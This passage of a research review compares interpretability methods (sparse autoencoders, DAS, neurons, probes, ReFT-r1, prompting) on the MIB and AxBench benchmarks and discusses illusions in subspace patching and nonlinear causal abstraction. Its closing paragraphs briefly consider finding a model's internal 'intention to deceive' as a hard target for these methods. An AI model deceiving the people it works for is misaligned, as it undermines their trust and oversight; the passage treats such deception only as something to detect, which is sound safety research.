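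Replacing activations with the worst autoencoder's reconstructions, without any swap, left the model with only 56% of its knowledge about the cities, compared with 95% for the top-k autoencoder. Reconstructions from one of the other autoencoders left the model with 1% of its knowledge, yet swaps with the same autoencoder changed the country correctly 86% of the time. The paper doesn't explain this difference.

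DAS found directions that separate country from continent, so a linear autoencoder could in principle have found them too. But the experiment used only 40 cities, and the researchers split pairs of cities, rather than individual cities, between training and testing. The 94% result therefore doesn't show that the directions work for new cities.

### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended these tests into the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which has public leaderboards and private test data. It uses the models Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. The four main tasks are working out which of two people received something, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about colours, and answering school science questions.

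The benchmark has two tracks. One, circuit localization, tests methods for finding the components and connections that a model needs for a task. To test a candidate circuit, the researchers replace the values of everything outside it with values from a different input. They then measure the gap between how strongly the circuit and the full model favour the right answer. The score is the average gap over circuits of many sizes, where 0 is best and random circuits score about 0.7.

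This track also compares correlational and causal evidence. One of the best methods estimates the effect of an intervention on each connection. On the task with two people, it scored 0.01–0.04 for all four models (lower is better). A method called information flow routes instead links components when one's output resembles another's input. It scored 0.42 on GPT-2 Small but 0.69–0.83 on the other three models, about the same as random circuits. It did much better on arithmetic, scoring 0.22, so similarity is sometimes a useful clue.

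The other track, causal variable localization, tests whether part of an activation plays the role of one step in an algorithm. In 17 + 25, for example, adding 7 and 5 carries a one into the tens column, but 30 + 47 has no carry. If researchers have found where the model stores the carry, copying that part of the activation from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of swaps that give the expected answer. This track also includes city questions from RAVEL.

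The table shows the average percentage over all layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | Gemma | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country of a city | Llama | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Position of the right answer, colours | Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
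| Position of the right answer, science | Gemma | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Carried one | Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The latents did about as well as neurons on the city questions but clearly worse on the position of the right answer. At the best layer, swapping the whole activation worked better for the position than swapping selected latents. The researchers selected both neurons and latents by learning from swaps which ones to use, so a selection method that looked only at correlation can't explain the latents' low scores.

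The colour questions had only 110 training examples, which may have put the latents at a disadvantage because there are more of them to choose from. But the gap was only slightly smaller on the science questions, which had 2,251. The results for the carried one are harder to interpret because even DAS did poorly, and on Gemma every method was at chance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues point out that these models may not add by carrying a one.

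Later submissions improved on DAS but not on autoencoders. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team entered this track, with two methods that add nonlinear functions to DAS. On Llama, the better method raised the average score from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country, and from 63% to 72% for language. It made no difference for the carried one.

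### Recognising a concept and producing it

Interchange interventions require questions with definite answers. Steering can test concepts that don't involve a definite answer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, because researchers only need to check whether the concept appears in the text the model writes.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the same methods on both recognising and producing concepts. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, taken from the published labels of autoencoder latents. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept, and methods that needed labelled data got 144 examples per concept.

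To evaluate steering, a language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. A response with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, but a single zero makes the overall score zero.

| Method | Recognising the concept (AUC) | Producing it (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
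| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen by its AUC on the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe was one of the best methods at recognising concepts but one of the worst at producing them. Its responses averaged 0.098. A response with no zero on any criterion scores at least 1, so more than 90% of the probe's responses scored zero on at least one criterion. A probe only has to separate two groups of texts, and it can do this with directions that have little effect on what the model writes next. Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks and did well at both.

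The last two rows of the table differ only in the choice of latent, so they are a more controlled comparison. Choosing the latent that best recognised the concept raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Better recognition therefore didn't lead to better control. The recognition task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

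The benchmark may underestimate autoencoders because their automatically generated labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the benchmark tests whether the latent can produce a concept it never represented. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the labels account for at least part of the poor result.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the problem lies in choosing latents by the texts that activate them. They start by listing the 20 output tokens that a latent's direction favours most. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. To get the output score, they turn the latent up strongly while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They then take the listed token that the model ranks highest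 and calculate

output score ≈ (1 − r/V) · p

Here *r* is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, *p* is its probability, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The score is close to 1 if the latent makes the model almost certain to choose a token from its list. Computing it requires one run of the model per latent and no labelled examples.

One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and favoured the same word as output. It had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Turning it up moderately had no effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that favoured "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up to the right strength made the model produce a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

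In general, latents in early layers had high input scores and those in late layers had high output scores. Few had both. Even an accurate label based on activating texts can therefore be a poor guide to how the latent affects the output.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
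|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, repeated with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, repeated with selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as published in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over the published scores. Much of this improvement was present before any selection, perhaps because the repeat experiment used different instructions or because the language model's judgements vary. Selection then raised the repeat experiment's score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

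The comparison with ReFT-r1 is also uneven, because selection removes every concept whose latent has a low output score, while ReFT-r1's average includes all the concepts. A fair comparison would test both methods on the concepts that remain. The result does show that a quick intervention can identify latents that steer well, but selection doesn't help with the concepts it removes.

Research from 2026 gives some support to both sides. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents with the highest correlation scores is not the best approach across several tasks and steering methods. It suggests adding related latents that feature splitting has separated from them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, on AxBench when a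 supervised procedure selected and labelled the latents. Even the steps that assessed only interpretability picked latents with a surprisingly strong effect on the labelled concept. Careful labels may therefore predict a latent's effect better than the published labels suggest.

AxBench also omits RAVEL's check for changes to other concepts, which steering often caused in the earlier experiments on artificial text. It does check that the response is fluent and on topic.

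### When interventions mislead

A defender of correlational methods can object that causal methods also produce false results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns of an illusion in subspace patching, an interchange intervention on one direction or several. The illusion can occur in either case.

Patching can mislead because it can change a network's output even when the network never used the patched activation to distinguish the inputs. For example, an activation might have two numbers, of which only the second affects later layers. If the activation is (1, 0) for Paris and (−1, 0) for Tokyo, later layers can't use it to tell the cities apart. But if we replace the Paris activation's component along the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), with Tokyo's, the Paris activation changes from (1, 0) to about (0, −1). The second number is now −1, so the output can change.

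DAS could choose this diagonal direction, because it searches for any direction that gives the expected answer when swapped. Swapping the whole activation would expose the mistake, because it would turn (1, 0) into (−1, 0), leave the second number at 0 and have no effect.

But a direction that includes an unused part isn't always an illusion. Suppose the activations are (1, 0.5) for Paris and (−1, −0.5) for Tokyo. The second number now carries information about the city, and later layers use it. Swapping Paris for Tokyo along the diagonal changes the second number from 0.5 to −1, instead of to Tokyo's actual value of −0.5. The swap therefore exaggerates a real effect. Researchers have to check whether the part that affects the output also varies with the concept.

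More flexible methods have a deeper problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, the approach behind DAS and the benchmark's second track. It proves that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any function, however complex, to do so.

The addition task shows roughly how this is possible. Suppose researchers want to remove the carried one in 17 + 25, so that the network answers 32 instead of 42. An unrestricted function could convert the activation into a "carry" and a remainder. After the researchers change the carry, the function could convert the result into an activation that makes the network answer 32, such as the one for 20 + 12. The swap succeeds even if the network doesn't represent a carried one, because the function has done the addition. The same method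 could work on a random network, as long as some activation produces each answer.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear functions, which assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this hypothesis, there is no principled way to decide how complex the functions may be. Control tasks address a similar problem with probes.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues say that further tests must show whether the nonlinear methods submitted to the benchmark found variables in the model or learned those variables on their own. The concern may be smaller than it sounds, because the team used the most flexible component only during training, and a simpler version scored about as well. Running the same search on a random network, as in the earlier controls for probes, would help settle the question.

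These objections show that a successful swap isn't proof by itself, but it is still stronger evidence than an accurate probe. A probe can be perfectly accurate even if the information it reads has no effect on the network, whereas a successful swap has to change the output in the predicted way. Testing on new inputs makes memorisation harder, and the isolation score rules out directions that change everything at once.

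### What the better methods need

DAS scores higher than autoencoders partly because researchers train it on pairs of inputs labelled with the answer the model should give after the swap. The benchmark provides 100,000 training examples for the city questions and 34,400 for addition. DAS also learns new directions for each variable, while a single autoencoder has to provide latents for every concept in the text.

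The comparison with DAS is therefore unfair as a contest between methods of discovery, but more useful as an estimate of what is possible. DAS and autoencoders both use linear directions in the same activations, so a high DAS score suggests that better directions than the autoencoders' were available, provided the swaps are not an illusion.

The comparison with neurons is much fairer, because researchers in the benchmark used the same supervision to select neurons and latents. It is also more damaging to autoencoders. They didn't make selection easier on these tasks, as they should by separating concepts that neurons mix together. However, the tasks cover only a few variables and published autoencoders.

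In AxBench, the probe and ReFT-r1 were trained on the same 144 labelled examples per concept, so the large difference between their steering scores can't be due to the amount of data. ReFT-r1's training was more relevant to steering, because it rewarded directions that made the model write text containing the concept. Prompting needed only a description of the concept and steered best, but a prompt doesn't reveal where the model represents the concept.

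The autoencoder trains without labels, but the results in its favour depend on additional information. Arad and colleagues select latents by intervening on them, and Jørgensen and Hansen's best results use supervision. Arad and colleagues' output score is easier to obtain than supervision and could be computed for every latent in a dictionary, but it only measures whether a latent promotes certain words. A latent that makes a model more willing to deceive might have no characteristic words and so get a low score.

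Interchange interventions are also harder to use for such concepts. Researchers know that a model should answer "Japan" after they copy Tokyo's country into Paris. If they copied a supposed intention to deceive from one conversation into another, they would have to decide what the model should say differently, and many answers might be acceptable. They can't start training DAS until they have decided.
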